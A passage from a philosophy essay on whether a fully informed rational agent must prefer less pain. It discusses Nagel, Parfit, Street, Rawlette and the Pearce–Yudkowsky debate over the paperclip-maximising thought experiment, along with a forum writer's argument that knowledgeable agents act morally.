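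This seems to be a good answer to Paul on new experiences, since it lets an agent choose rationally without acquaintance, though assigning the probabilities may be hard. But it doesn't help the claim about hedonic value much, because the probabilities concern how much the agent would in fact value the taste. If an agent were certain that agony would have a utility of 0 for it, the formula would give agony a value of 0.

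### A device for having other people's experiences

One contributor to an online forum imagines a "consciousness device" that would give agents unlimited acquaintance with anyone's experiences. Someone who links it to a typist's brain has the typist's experience instead of her own for a while, then returns to her own life and remembers it. A person who had never seen anything dark could use the device to find out that some things look darker than others. In the same way, an agent whose own experiences were all neutral could find out that some experiences feel better than others. The writer predicts that agents who could use the device on anyone, and who reasoned freely about what matters, would act to reduce suffering.

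The device would provide something that Mary lacked in her room. But suppose the surgeon links it to his patient in outcome B, in which she feels the whole operation. If the device replaces his whole experience with hers, he cannot compare it with anything while it lasts and must do so afterwards, from memory. If he forgets the pain, as she does, he will know no more about it than before. Acquaintance is therefore useful only to an agent who remembers the experience reasonably well, and remembering a pain does not hurt as much as feeling it.

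If the surgeon instead keeps his own thoughts while linked, he remembers that he is safe and that the link will soon end. The patient has no such comfort, and her experience may be so bad partly because she is trapped in it. He would then feel something similar to what she feels, but not identical to it.

The forum writer suggests that an unconscious artificial agent could do without the device, because it could build a conscious, trustworthy second agent and ask it what its experiences are like. However good the reports were, the first agent would still be in Mary's position before the burn. The first agent would learn that the second calls some of its experiences bad, and could use this to predict the second agent's behavior.

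### Modelling suffering without undergoing it

Participants in a 2013 online debate discussed whether a mind could model someone else's suffering accurately without undergoing it or being moved by it. One participant suggested that a mind might fully represent another's mental states without experiencing them, or might use one kind of experience to model a different kind. A mind could also reproduce the suffering in an isolated part of itself, so that the feeling did not affect the rest of its thinking.

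Suppose the surgeon is an artificial mind that models the patient in this way. If nothing in the model feels anything, the surgeon may predict every change in the patient's brain and everything she would say about the pain, but it still lacks what Mary gained. If the sealed compartment does feel pain, something inside the surgeon is acquainted with it. But the part that makes decisions receives only a description from the compartment, so it is no better informed than if the patient had described the pain to it.

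The surgeon could open the compartment and let itself feel the pain. It would then probably be moved, as Mørch would predict, but by its own pain. The easiest way to end that pain would be to stop modelling the patient, which wouldn't help her. To be moved on her behalf, the surgeon must also believe that she feels something similar and care that she does, and acquaintance with the pain guarantees neither. This suggests that an accurate model need not move the mind that uses it, although the mind could gain the knowledge Mary gained only from a model that includes the feeling.

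### Full-information theories of value

Several philosophers have used the idea of a fully informed person to explain what is good for somebody, or what somebody has reason to do. In 1979, Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind all the relevant available information. In 1986, Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want. For example, a dehydrated traveller may crave milk when clear fluids would do him more good. A version of him who knew everything about his condition would want his actual self to want clear fluids.

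Lewis gave acquaintance a larger role, suggesting in 1989 that something is a value if we would be disposed to want to desire it once we had imagined it as fully as possible. In 1994, Michael Smith held that people have reason to do what they would want themselves to do if they were fully rational. Being fully rational includes having all the relevant true beliefs and a coherent set of desires, in his view.

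These theories describe full information more carefully than most defenders of the claim about hedonic value do, but they use it differently. They infer what is good, or what a person has reason to do, from what she would want if she were informed, whereas defenders of the claim infer what an informed person must want from the fact that one experience feels better than another. Brandt's theory doesn't guarantee that inference, because if somebody's indifference to pain survived all the information, he would have no grounds for calling it irrational. Lewis accepted that what counts as a value depends on what people like us are disposed to want, and that other creatures might be different. Smith's theory is more favourable to the claim, because he thought that our talk of reasons presupposes that all fully rational people would end up wanting the same things. But it is an open question whether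 they would, and someone who denies that information can settle a preference will not grant that they would.

The main objections to these theories concern the fully informed person. David Velleman objected to Brandt that people can represent the same facts in many ways, and that these move them differently. The surgeon could learn about his patient's pain from a number on a chart, a recording of her heart rate, or her own account. If these would lead him to different preferences, there may be no fact about what he would want on the basis of the information alone. Someone who thinks acquaintance is essential can reply that having an experience is the best way to represent it. This reply is reasonable for a single pain, but it helps less with facts about how many people are in pain or how likely the pain is.

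David Sobel considered what would happen if a person had to experience many different lives to compare them. If she lived them one after another, the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. Someone who has already lived in great luxury may find an ordinary life dull, though she would have enjoyed it if it had come first. Some lives also depend on ignorance. Nobody who remembers other ways of living can know what it is like to live in a closed religious community and never have known anything else. Sobel also considered giving the person amnesia after each life and returning all the memories at the end, but we have no particular reason to trust the judgment of someone who has just recovered the memories of countless lives.

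Connie Rosati raised a related problem. To know what living a life is like, a person may need the character of whoever is living it, and nobody can be both timid and fearless at the same time. One person may therefore be unable to appreciate every life from a single point of view. And if gaining all this information changed a person's character, it would be unclear why her original self should accept the advice of the person she became.

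People face something like this last problem in ordinary life. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it greatly changes somebody's point of view, for instance by revising her core preferences. The post on decision theory describes someone who now values her friends' company more than that of a child she might have, but knows that becoming a parent would reverse this. She knows both utility functions but not which one to use, and the method for tasting Vegemite doesn't help her choose between them.

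A defender of the other-things-equal claim can avoid much of this, because outcomes A and B differ only in whether the patient is in pain. The surgeon can compare these outcomes without knowing every possible life. It would be surprising if agony seemed better to him than no pain merely because he learned about them in the wrong order.

But a difficulty remains, because information may change people. Suppose the surgeon uses the device on hundreds of patients and can no longer bear the thought of pain. He now prefers A, but he may also refuse to perform operations his patients badly need. The experience has changed what he wants, but that doesn't show the change was rational. Even if every agent who used the device came to prefer A, a follower of Hume could say that the device had given them all the same passion.

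### The knowledge the claim needs

Knowledge of facts alone is probably not enough for the other-things-equal claim. An agent who had never felt anything could agree that the patient is desperate for the pain to stop, and that everyone calls such pain bad, without grasping what is bad about it. A defender of the claim needs an agent who has felt pain like the patient's and remembers it well enough to compare it with feeling nothing. The agent must also know that the patient is feeling such pain, and this belief about another mind is supported by ordinary evidence.

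The defender should not also require that the agent care about the experience. If fully knowing a pain included wanting to prevent it, no fully informed agent could be indifferent, but only because of how we had defined "fully informed". The defender has to allow that someone might have the knowledge without the preference, and then argue that such a person is irrational.

This notion of knowledge limits which agents the claim covers. A mind that has never felt anything isn't fully informed, so its indifference to pain isn't a counterexample to the claim, but the claim doesn't imply that it is irrational either. If language models feel nothing and know of pain only from text, they are in this group. People who have never felt pain worse than a headache are only partly informed about torture, though Friedman's shark example suggests that they know enough to have a rational preference against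 it.

The total claim requires much more knowledge, because an agent who ranked every option by total hedonic value would need precise comparisons between all possible experiences, including those of other species. The objections of Sobel and Rosati apply in full here. According to Lee, knowing what an experience is like puts someone in a position to know at least approximately how good or bad it is. That is enough to rank 0 above −10, but it may not be enough to rank a certain −4 above an even chance of 0 or −10, since the expected values differ by only one. A defender could suppose that the agent has accurate measurements instead of acquaintance, but an agent with only the measurements, like Mary before she burned her hand, would not know what pain is like.

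## Whether feeling good is a reason for preference

Suppose the surgeon has felt pain like his patient's and remembers it well. He knows she will feel such pain in outcome B and nothing in outcome A. According to premise 3, he then knows a reason to prefer A. Other considerations may outweigh this reason, and it may fail to move him.

Some defenders of the premise rely on cases in which indifference to pain seems absurd. Others argue that badness is part of what people feel when they are in pain, so anyone who knows what pain feels like knows the reason to avoid it. Most of these arguments start from a person's own pain, where the premise is easiest to believe.

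### Nagel on pain

Nagel, in *The Limits of Objectivity*, a lecture published in 1980, gave an early version of an argument that he also made in his book *The View from Nowhere*. It concerns simple pains and pleasures of the senses, such as the pain of a burn. We can set it out like this:

1. Someone who feels such a pain wants it to stop, without deciding to, being taught to or needing a further reason.
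2. He wants it to stop because it is bad. It doesn't become bad because he wants it to stop.
3. When we look at the pain from outside, as one event in the world among others, we have to take some view of its value.
4. The least plausible view is that it has no value of any kind, because then we could not even say that someone has a reason to keep his hand off a hot stove.
5. So people have a reason to avoid pain.

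Nagel did not offer this as a proof, because he thought logic alone could not settle what reasons there are, just as it cannot prove from how things look that there is an external world. In both cases, we have to compare the possibilities and accept the most plausible one given everything else we believe. He said that Hume's man, who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, may not be contradicting himself or expecting anything false, but is still unreasonable. So if rationality is only coherence, Nagel has not shown that an agent who is indifferent to pain is irrational, and any inconsistency would have to come from premise 4.

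Step 2 is the most doubtful. Heathwood's attitude theory reverses it by holding that a sensation is unpleasant because the person wants it not to occur. Hookom, in *But What Kind of Badness?*, also thinks that Nagel relied on an implausible description of what pain is like. Hookom prefers Kant's view that the badness of pain is conditional on desire, and argues from the case of grief that particular pains may not be bad even if pain as such is. Nagel could answer that he was discussing burns and headaches, not grief. But if Hookom is right about burns too, someone who did not mind being burned would have no reason to avoid it, and premise 3 would be false of that person.

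Nagel's best support for step 2 is a contrast between pains and ambitions. Someone who badly wants to become a first-rate pianist has a reason to practise, but other people have little reason to care whether she succeeds. Her reason depends on an aim she has adopted. But a severe headache is bad whatever the person's values are. The philosopher Thomas Hill finds this plausible in Nagel's examples but doubts that it is true in general.

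Nagel also argued that anyone's pain gives everyone a reason to want it to stop. He imagined a hospital patient with severe burns who understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, but asks why the pain of the man groaning in the next bed should give him a reason to want that man to have one. Nagel answered that the other man's pain is just as awful. In *The view from nowhere*, Nagel (1986) added that when I feel my pain to be bad, the thought that it is mine plays no part. Rachels (2002) tested several arguments of this kind against egoism and concluded that only an appeal to introspection has any force.

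Carlson (1990), in *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value*, objected that the equal awfulness of two people's pains gives everyone a reason only if awfulness is already the kind of thing that gives everyone a reason. Carlson was attacking premise 5, but we can raise a similar doubt about premise 3. "Awful" may describe how a pain feels, or it may mean that there is a reason to avoid the pain. Hume could accept that a pain feels awful and still ask why it follows that there is a reason to avoid it.

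Nagel also considered whether such reasons could exist. The philosopher J. L. Mackie had argued that objective values would have to be very strange, unlike anything else in the universe. Nagel replied that the badness of pain is just the fact that there is a reason to want it to stop, not a further property of the pain. In discussion, Mackie answered that we don't need reasons to explain anything that happens, so we have no grounds for believing in them. Nagel thought this begged the question, because a claim about what people have reason to do is not meant to explain events. Decades later, in *Mind and Cosmos*, he took the same position on the badness of pain.

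This seems a fair answer to Mackie, but it means that explaining events cannot count as evidence for reasons either. Nagel had to rely on how hard it is to deny that pain is bad. He admitted that he found his conclusion self-evident and therefore had trouble finding anything more certain to support it.

### Indifference to future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) described a man whose indifference to some of his own pain seems plainly irrational. The man cares equally about all his future pains and pleasures, except that he never cares about those on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives, he cares about what is happening to him in the normal way. He would therefore choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday, even though he knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more and that he will be the one in pain.

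The man has no false beliefs and does not misjudge the means to his ends, so Hume could not call his indifference unreasonable. If it is still unreasonable, Hume was wrong about what makes a preference unreasonable.

Sharon Street's paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) defends the man. She thinks nothing is valuable independently of what people value, and she asked what somebody with this pattern of concern would have to be like. The philosopher Richard Chappell's blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes two versions of the man from her paper.

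In one version, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he arranges for the agony to fall on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he tries to cancel it. It is almost as if a different agent took over his body every Tuesday, and the agents from the other days worked against it. We may find this man disturbing because his preferences conflict, or because his earlier selves treat his Tuesday self badly, rather than because indifference to pain is irrational.

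In the other version, his attitude to Tuesday pain never changes, even on Tuesdays. Street calls this man Indy, and supposes that some odd evolutionary history has given him a regular psychological cycle in which he becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, like a Buddhist monk walking calmly over hot coals. He doesn't mind the pain at the time, so it makes sense that he doesn't dread it beforehand or regret it afterwards. When we imagine Indy in this much detail, he no longer seems obviously irrational.

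Chappell objects that Indy may not suffer on Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded his pain. His preferences may therefore depend on how the pain feels rather than on which day it is. The hedonic value of his Tuesday pains may be close to zero, as it may be in patients with pain asymbolia. If so, his indifference to them is not a counterexample to the other-things-equal claim.

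Chappell suggests a test in which Indy must choose between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience. The Tuesday session causes intense suffering, and if necessary the machine makes him believe that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself from the suffering. The Wednesday session causes moderate suffering. If Indy chooses the Wednesday session, he cares about Tuesday suffering after all, but if he chooses the Tuesday session, he no longer seems reasonable.

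This is a good reply to Street, because it separates indifference to Tuesdays from the absence of suffering. But Chappell's verdict on a man who chooses Tuesday is still an intuition. The best explanation of that intuition is that his preferences are arbitrary. He agrees that two pains would feel the same but treats them differently because of the name of a day.

Arbitrariness is not enough to establish premise 3, though. An agent that was indifferent to pain on every day would draw no arbitrary line between days, and its preferences would be simpler than ours. Parfit's case may show that an agent that cares about some pains has to care about others just like them, but it doesn't show that an agent has to care about any pains at all.

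### The agony argument

In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit considered a more thorough indifference. He imagined someone who knows that he will be in agony, and who has no desire to avoid it even after thinking carefully about all the relevant facts. The agony would not interfere with anything else he wants. Parfit used the case against subjectivism about reasons, the view that people have reason only to satisfy their present desires. The argument, as T. R. Edward presents it, is short:

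1. This person has a reason to avoid future agony.
2. Subjectivism implies that he has no such reason.
3. So subjectivism is false.

Step 2 depends on the word "present". Someone in agony normally wants it to stop, so a subjectivist who counts future desires can agree that the man has a reason to avoid future agony. This subjectivist accepts something like premise 3 for a person's own pains, but thinks the reason comes from what the person will want, whereas Parfit thought it came from what agony is like.

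Choices about taste help test this disagreement. I may choose strawberry ice cream over vanilla because I want strawberry, or because I will enjoy it more. Parfit and the philosopher Thomas Scanlon held that the pleasure gives me the reason. Sobel (2005) criticised both accounts in *Pain for Objectivists* and concluded that nobody yet had a plausible alternative to the view that desires ground such reasons. On an attitude theory of pleasure, the two explanations are hard to tell apart, because enjoying the taste consists in wanting it.

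Bernard Williams would have rejected step 1. In *Internal and External Reasons* (1979), he defended internalism about reasons, the view that Kahane attacked with the example of Mary. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If a person has a reason to do something, he could do it for that reason, and the reason would then help to explain his action.
2. Nothing explains an action unless it connects with something that motivates the agent.
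3. If the agent lacks the motivation now, he would have to gain it by deliberating well.
4. Deliberation has to begin from motivations he already has.
5. So a person has a reason only if he could reach it by sound deliberation from his existing motivations.

Williams thought that people sometimes have no reason to do what they feel like doing. If a man wants a gin and tonic, and believes that a bottle of petrol contains gin, he has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it. Williams also counted imagination as part of deliberation, and vividly imagining agony would give almost anyone a desire to avoid it. But if someone had no false beliefs, vividly imagined the agony, and still had no desire to avoid it, Williams would say that he had no reason to avoid it. On this view, we could call him imprudent or very strange, but we could not say that he was failing to recognize a reason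 he had.

Parfit would reject the first step of Williams's argument, because he thought a fact can count in favour of an action even if no amount of deliberation would lead the agent to act on it. To some extent, they were using "reason" to mean different things, and Parfit came to believe that Williams had never understood his concept of a reason. Examining agony more closely can't settle the disagreement, because both philosophers could agree on everything about how it feels. The claim is about every possible rational agent, and on Williams's view premise 3 is true of practically every human being but not of every such agent.

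Even if Parfit is right, the argument also has a gap. Parfit (2001) distinguished what we have most reason to want, which depends on the facts, from what it is most rational to want, which depends on our beliefs. Someone who drinks poison believing it is water has a reason not to drink it, but isn't irrational. A fully informed agent knows the facts about pain, but it could know them without recognising that they are reasons. Premise 4 concerns only reasons that the agent recognises, so premise 3 has to mean that anyone who knows the feeling also recognises the reason.

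### Goodness as part of the feeling

We could close this gap if people felt the goodness of pleasure. Goldstein (1989), in *Pleasure and pain*, holds that all pleasure is good and all pain is bad in itself, at all times and in all societies. He explains that people prefer pleasure to pain because they have reason to seek pleasure and avoid pain. In his view, humans, and to some degree many animals, are intelligent enough to be guided by such reasons.

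Goldstein's explanation has an advantage over a simple version of Hume's. If nothing about pleasure counted in its favour, it would be a remarkable coincidence that everyone likes it. But an attitude theorist can explain the coincidence by saying that we call a sensation pleasant only if its subject wants it. Natural selection can explain why people want the taste of sugar and want to avoid the feeling of a burn. Goldstein's explanation therefore supports premise 3 only if it is better than these explanations, and it already assumes that pleasure gives us reasons.

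Sharon Hewitt Rawlette gives a more direct argument. She calls her position analytic hedonism, and holds that to be good in itself is to have a certain felt quality, which all pleasant experiences share. She asks us to imagine a scientist listing all the qualities in human experience. The scientist records colours, sounds and smells, but also finds two qualities that can only be described as "good" and "bad". If Rawlette is right, an accurate description of an experience includes its value. *Is the esse of intrinsic value percipi?* (Sprigge 2000) had earlier discussed a similar theory sympathetically.

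The usual objection, from G. E. Moore, is that someone can know that an experience is pleasant and still ask whether it is good, which suggests that "pleasant" and "good" have different meanings. Allan Gibbard similarly argues that if the words had the same meaning, it would be incoherent to say that not everything pleasant is good.

Rawlette replies that "good" has several meanings. A torturer's enjoyment of his work is pleasant, but it isn't good overall, because a tendency to enjoy torture does so much harm, so it makes sense to say that not everything pleasant is good. But she thinks it would make no sense to say that pleasant feelings are bad in themselves in every way. If someone said this sincerely, we would wonder whether he was talking about the same feelings.

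We probably would wonder. But Mackie denied that anything was objectively good, and nobody concluded that he had never felt pleasure or did not know the word. Rawlette has to say that Mackie misunderstood what "good in itself" means. It seems more natural to say that he understood it and was asking the further question of whether anyone has a reason to want the feeling.

Rawlette also argues that the badness of pain must be a quality of the experience, not just a tendency to avoid it. Reflexes can occur without any conscious feeling, so the badness can't be avoidance behaviour. Newborn babies feel pain but presumably don't make plans, so it can't be a plan to avoid the pain. And an injection of adrenaline can contribute to either a good or a bad mood, depending on the situation, so it can't be a state of the body.

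She supports this with the work of the surgeon Paul Brand, whose leprosy patients could no longer feel pain in their hands and feet. Brand gave them gloves and socks with pressure sensors that warned them when they were injuring themselves, but the patients often carried on regardless. He then tried a system that caused pain in a part of the body that could still feel it, and the patients switched the system off.

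Brand's experience is good evidence that pain moves people in a way that a warning doesn't, but it does not show that pain gives them a reason. The patients had an excellent reason to heed the warnings, since they stood to lose fingers and toes, but that reason did not move them. The painful signal moved them to do something they had good reason not to do. So pain's power to move people is at best indirect evidence about what they have reason to do.

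Broi (2026), in *The Subjectivity Argument against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure*, examines an argument that threatens every theory on which pleasure is valuable in itself. If pleasure essentially involves its subject's attitudes, its value seems to be subjective. Broi thinks defenders of pleasure's value can resist the existing version of this argument. Rawlette, for instance, would deny that pleasure consists of attitudes.

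Neil Sinhababu, in a 2010 paper, argued that introspection is the only trustworthy source of moral belief. His argument has four steps:

1. People disagree widely about morality, and when two people disagree at least one of them is wrong.
2. So the ways in which people usually form moral beliefs must be unreliable.
3. Introspection of our own experiences is a reliable exception, and it shows us that pleasure is good.
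4. So we should believe that pleasure is good, along with whatever follows from this, and drop our other moral beliefs.

Sinhababu compares pleasure to the experience of seeing a lemon. We can tell that the yellow is bright by attending to the experience, and he thinks we can tell that pleasure is good in the same way.

Step 1 assumes that there are moral truths, which a follower of Hume may deny. Step 3 relies on introspection, but philosophers who introspect disagree about whether pleasures share any quality, and those who find one disagree about whether it amounts to goodness. If disagreement makes other methods unreliable, it should count against introspection too.

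Introspection may also support less than Sinhababu needs. Most people who attend to a pleasure will agree that they like it and that there is nothing wrong with it. But the other-things-equal claim is about how an agent should rank outcomes, most of which the agent isn't experiencing, and it is hard to see how anyone could learn how to rank them by examining a present feeling. A person may like every pleasure he has had and still see no mistake in declining another.

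### Evolutionary debunking

Evolution can explain why people think pain is bad, whether or not it is. Street based a general argument on this in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). *Applications in Metaethics* (2013), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, gives her definition of normative realism as the view that some normative truths hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. Street starts from the hypothesis that natural selection and other evolutionary factors have hugely influenced those attitudes, and asks how that influence relates to the independent truths.

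If there is no relation, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if evolution had led us to the truth. If there is a relation, the realist presumably has to say that our ancestors survived because they could detect truths about value. Street thinks this is a poor scientific explanation. Parents who wanted to kill their newborn children would have left fewer descendants than parents who wanted to look after them. This explains why we value our children, whether or not there is any independent truth about their value. Similarly, animals that hated being burned would have outlived those that didn't.

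Street also illustrates the problem with characters whose values are bizarre but perfectly coherent. One is a Caligula who values torturing people above everything else, and another cares only about counting blades of grass. She argues that if there were a moral truth independent of all attitudes, we would have no more reason than they do to think we had found it. We would be like people who believe they hold the winning ticket in an enormous lottery.

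The comparison with a lottery is doubtful. We know that each ticket has the same chance because we know how the lottery works. We have no such knowledge about systems of values. It seems reasonable to think that agony being bad is more likely than counting grass being the only good. Street could answer that evolution also gave us this sense of what is likely.

Katia Vavova raises a difficulty for debunking arguments in general. If they rely on the principle that we should give up a belief when we have good reason to think it mistaken, evolution gives us no such reason unless we already know something about which moral beliefs are true. If they rely instead on the principle that we should give up any belief we cannot support without relying on beliefs of the same kind, we would also have to give up our trust in our senses and in almost everything else. Berker (2014), in *Does Evolutionary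 Psychology Show That Normativity Is Mind-Dependent?*, likewise argues that the evolutionary origins of our values show little about what ultimately grounds normativity.

Defenders of hedonic value reply more specifically that the argument does not apply to introspection of pain. Evolution explains why burns hurt, but people know that they hurt from having been burned. If badness is part of the feeling, as Rawlette holds, natural selection produced both the badness and our awareness of it. There would be no coincidence to explain, because people would not have to detect a truth outside themselves.

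Street answers by proposing that pain is a sensation that the creature having it takes, without reflection, to count in favour of whatever would avoid or stop it. On this definition, pain is bad partly because of the creature's attitude, so introspecting pain reveals a value that depends on attitudes. Realists who instead treat pain as a sensation that could occur without the attitude have to explain why evolution gave us a negative attitude to the very sensation that is independently bad.

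Rawlette would say that the feeling of badness is neither a neutral sensation nor an attitude to one. This seems to avoid Street's dilemma, but it relies heavily on introspection. Delon draws on Nietzsche and cognitive science to question how reliable introspection is, even about suffering. It would be very odd to be wrong about whether a burn hurts, but less odd to be wrong about whether its badness is a simple quality or an attitude, since philosophers on one side or the other must be wrong about that.

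The reply therefore protects premise 1 much better than premise 3. Evolution gives us no grounds to doubt that some experiences feel better than others. But we would expect creatures like us to believe that this difference gives any agent a reason for preference, even if that belief were false.

### Pearce and Yudkowsky

In 2013 the philosopher David Pearce and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, argued about this on the online forum LessWrong. Their usual example was Clippy, an imaginary superintelligent machine that wants only to make paperclips. They disagreed about whether Clippy could fully understand human agony and not care about it.

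Pearce, whose side of the discussion appears in *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), argued that agony is a felt quality and that "being disturbing is intrinsic to the experience itself". In his view, a machine that found agony neutral would have failed to grasp what agony is like, even if it could predict everything that people in agony do. He compared such a machine to a scientist who can explain how bats navigate by echo but doesn't know how it feels.

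He gave the same account of people who enjoy the suffering of others. If a masochist is excited by a video of someone being hurt against her will, opioids released in his own brain give his picture of her experience a pleasant tone. That picture is inaccurate, because she is feeling nothing pleasant. Similarly, stimulating one part of the brain with electrodes can make everything seem funny. Someone in that state might laugh at his own child drowning, but nothing in the child's experience would be funny.

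Other participants objected that people have very different tastes. Pearce replied that nobody enjoys uncontrollable panic. He said that masochists enjoy pain only because it releases opioids in certain settings, and that they would stop enjoying it if a doctor blocked the opioids.

Yudkowsky accepted that happiness seems desirable in itself, and said that he had held a view like Pearce's in the 1990s. He had since come to explain the appearance differently:

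1. A person's brain contains information that represents his motivation to pursue something.
2. He has no access to how this information works, so he experiences it as a mysterious desirability in the pleasure.
3. When he imagines another mind that fully understands the pleasure, he uses his own brain to do so, and the same motivation comes with it.
4. He therefore imagines that the other mind must feel compelled too.
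5. But a mind built differently could understand the information in full, as a description of what moves human beings, without its having any effect on what the mind itself wanted.

Yudkowsky thought that a happy universe is better than one full of paperclips, because "better" refers to a standard that humans care about. Clippy could know what meets that standard and still make paperclips, just as we could know which universe contains the most paperclips and not want it.

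Pearce asked whether a mind without motivation would then be unable to feel bliss. He had heard that heroin can produce bliss without any desire, and he cited evidence that liking and wanting depend on different systems in the brain. Yudkowsky answered that people who have taken heroin want it again once it wears off. He suspected that a being with no desires or choices could not be happy, and that we think otherwise only because we imagine its state while keeping our own desires.

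Pearce's example counts against identifying pleasure with motivation, but it also raises a problem for his own view. If somebody can be in bliss and want nothing, he knows exactly what bliss is like and isn't motivated by it. Pearce could say that the person still ranks bliss above misery, since a preference doesn't require a feeling of wanting. But he would then need an argument that the person must rank them this way, and he could no longer rely on the feeling alone.

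He ran into a further problem when he tried to imagine Clippy's perspective. Suppose paperclips gave Clippy an experience whose value was as obvious to it as the value of bliss is to us. By Pearce's reasoning, a human who fully understood that experience could not be indifferent to paperclips. Pearce imagined a single mind with both kinds of experience, asked on what basis it would choose between them, and admitted that he was floundering. If there can be more than one kind of felt value, an agent can know a feeling completely without knowing how much weight to give it against the others.

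Pearce's account explains why agony seems bad to practically everyone who feels it, even if nobody has taught them that it is, and why people who enjoy cruelty seem to be missing something. It assumes that representing an experience accurately requires sharing its pleasant or unpleasant tone, and that anyone who shares the tone will care about the original experience. The first assumption is plausible if full knowledge of an experience requires acquaintance with it. The second is much weaker, because a surgeon who shares his patient's pain may only want his own pain to stop.

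Yudkowsky's account explains the same appearance, and also why it would seem to us that every mind must share our reaction even if some would not. It assumes that felt desirability is only information about motivation, which felt-quality theorists deny. If full knowledge requires acquaintance, a mind that only read this information would lack it, like Mary before she burned her hand, so its indifference would not be a counterexample to the claim. Yudkowsky would need a mind that had felt agony and still did not care about it. He gave reasons to think that our inability to imagine such a mind is poor evidence that it is impossible, but he did not show that it is possible.

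He was also attacking a stronger claim than premise 3. He took Pearce to believe that certain facts would move every possible mind that knew them, whereas premise 3 says only that an experience's feeling better is a reason to prefer it. Yudkowsky could agree that it is a reason by human standards and add that Clippy has no interest in such reasons. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, makes a similar point against philosophers who think we know mind-independent truths about what we ought to do. He argues that even if we know such truths, knowing them does not settle what to do. If he is right, an agent could accept that agony is bad, and that this is a reason to avoid it, and still prefer it without having overlooked anything.

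## Whether a rational agent must prefer what it recognises as better

Suppose that premise 3 is true, and that the surgeon recognises his patient's pain as a reason to prefer outcome A and sees no reason to prefer B. By premise 4, a rational agent's preferences follow the reasons it recognises, so the surgeon will prefer A if he is rational. Hume's man, who prefers what he acknowledges to be his lesser good, is a counterexample to premise 4 if he could exist without being irrational.

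### Judging and being moved

Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who judges that she ought to do something is necessarily moved to do it, at least a little. Externalists think the judgment moves her only if she also has a suitable desire, such as a desire to do what is right. The internalism that Williams defended is a different view, about which reasons a person has.

Internalists point out that motivation closely follows judgment. When an argument convinces someone that she was planning to vote for the wrong party, she usually comes to want to vote differently. Externalists can explain this by supposing that most people want to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be. The philosopher Michael Smith objected that this explanation attributes the wrong motive to good people. A good person helps her friend because she cares about her friend, not because she wants to do the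 right thing and has concluded that helping is right.

Externalists point to people who seem to make the judgment without the motivation. Alfred Mele described a woman who has helped her sick uncle for years. After a family tragedy, she becomes so depressed that she has no motivation to help him, though she still believes she ought to.

Smith's own version of internalism allows for the depressed woman. He held that someone who judges that she ought to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. This is close to premise 4, and she is not a counterexample to that premise, since she is failing by her own standards. She may not even violate it, because she may still prefer that her uncle gets help. The amoralist is a harder case. He knows what he ought to do, is neither depressed nor confused, and doesn't care. David Brink argued that we should take the possibility of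 such a person seriously. Anyone who thinks an amoralist can be perfectly rational has to reject premise 4.

There is some reason to call a person irrational if he believes that A is better than B in every way that matters but still prefers B. He seems incoherent, whatever A and B are. But he could become coherent either by starting to prefer A or by ceasing to believe that A is better, and coherence alone gives him no reason to choose one over the other. The defender therefore needs premise 3 to rule out the second option, on the grounds that a fully informed agent could not give up the belief without ignoring something it knows.

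Some philosophers also think it can be rational to go against one's judgment. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to hand over his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but he can't bring himself to do it. Nomy Arpaly and others have argued that Huck's sympathy is a response to good reasons that he overlooks when he judges what he ought to do. The case is persuasive, but it depends on Huck's judgment being wrong. If premise 3 is true, the surgeon's judgment that A is better is correct, so there is no mistake for his other feelings to correct.

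Matching preferences to judgments about what is better also raises a technical difficulty, because David Lewis proved that one simple rule for doing so conflicts with ordinary decision theory.

### From reward to morality

The forum writer who imagined the consciousness device has also argued that any conscious agent with enough knowledge acts morally. In his sense, a moral agent prioritises good experiences over bad ones and is fairly impartial about who has them, and it does so because it has recognised through its own reasoning that they are important. A robot that acts at random and happens to do only good things doesn't qualify, nor does a four-year-old who behaves well because she can't bear to see her parents upset.

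The argument follows the agent's development:

1. A conscious agent starts with something like reflexes. Some of its experiences feel good and others bad, and it learns to repeat whatever led to the good ones.
2. True beliefs usually help it to get what feels good, so it learns reliable ways of finding things out, and learns to act on the results.
3. It therefore comes to act rationally.
4. When it reasons about its own experience, it notices that intense pleasure and suffering hold its attention and seem important.
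5. It knows that other minds have similar experiences, so these seem important too.
6. The alternatives are that something else matters more, that nothing matters, or that each agent's biases settle what seems to matter. The agent finds these less convincing.
7. It therefore acts to reduce suffering and increase well-being.

The writer doesn't claim to have proved that a rational agent must prefer what it recognises as better. He compares the inference to predicting that the next swan in the park will be white after seeing ten white ones. Step 5 relies on thought experiments about pressing a button to prevent suffering.

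Step 3 depends on how he defines rational action. He says an agent acts rationally only if it takes action X whenever it has reliably learned that X is better than Y in some context or for some task. This definition already contains premise 4, with actions in place of preferences. An agent that is rational in this sense can't recognise that reducing suffering is better and then do something else.

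Step 2 has to show that agents will come to fit the definition, because the definition alone cannot show this. The example given is a caveman who throws two stones at the wall of his cave, finds that the first is more resistant, and keeps it to make a tool. He would learn to act on such discoveries because he wants a good tool. But he has learned only which stone is better for a task he already has. If he also concluded that it would be better to give the finished tool to a stranger, nothing in his training with stones would reward him for giving it away.

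The writer recognises part of this problem when he says that agents become rational by default, except where acting rationally directly interferes with reward or with other things they have incentives to do. But moral action often requires the agent to give something up, and then the exception applies. Step 7, in which morality takes priority over everything else, therefore doesn't follow from the usefulness of true beliefs.

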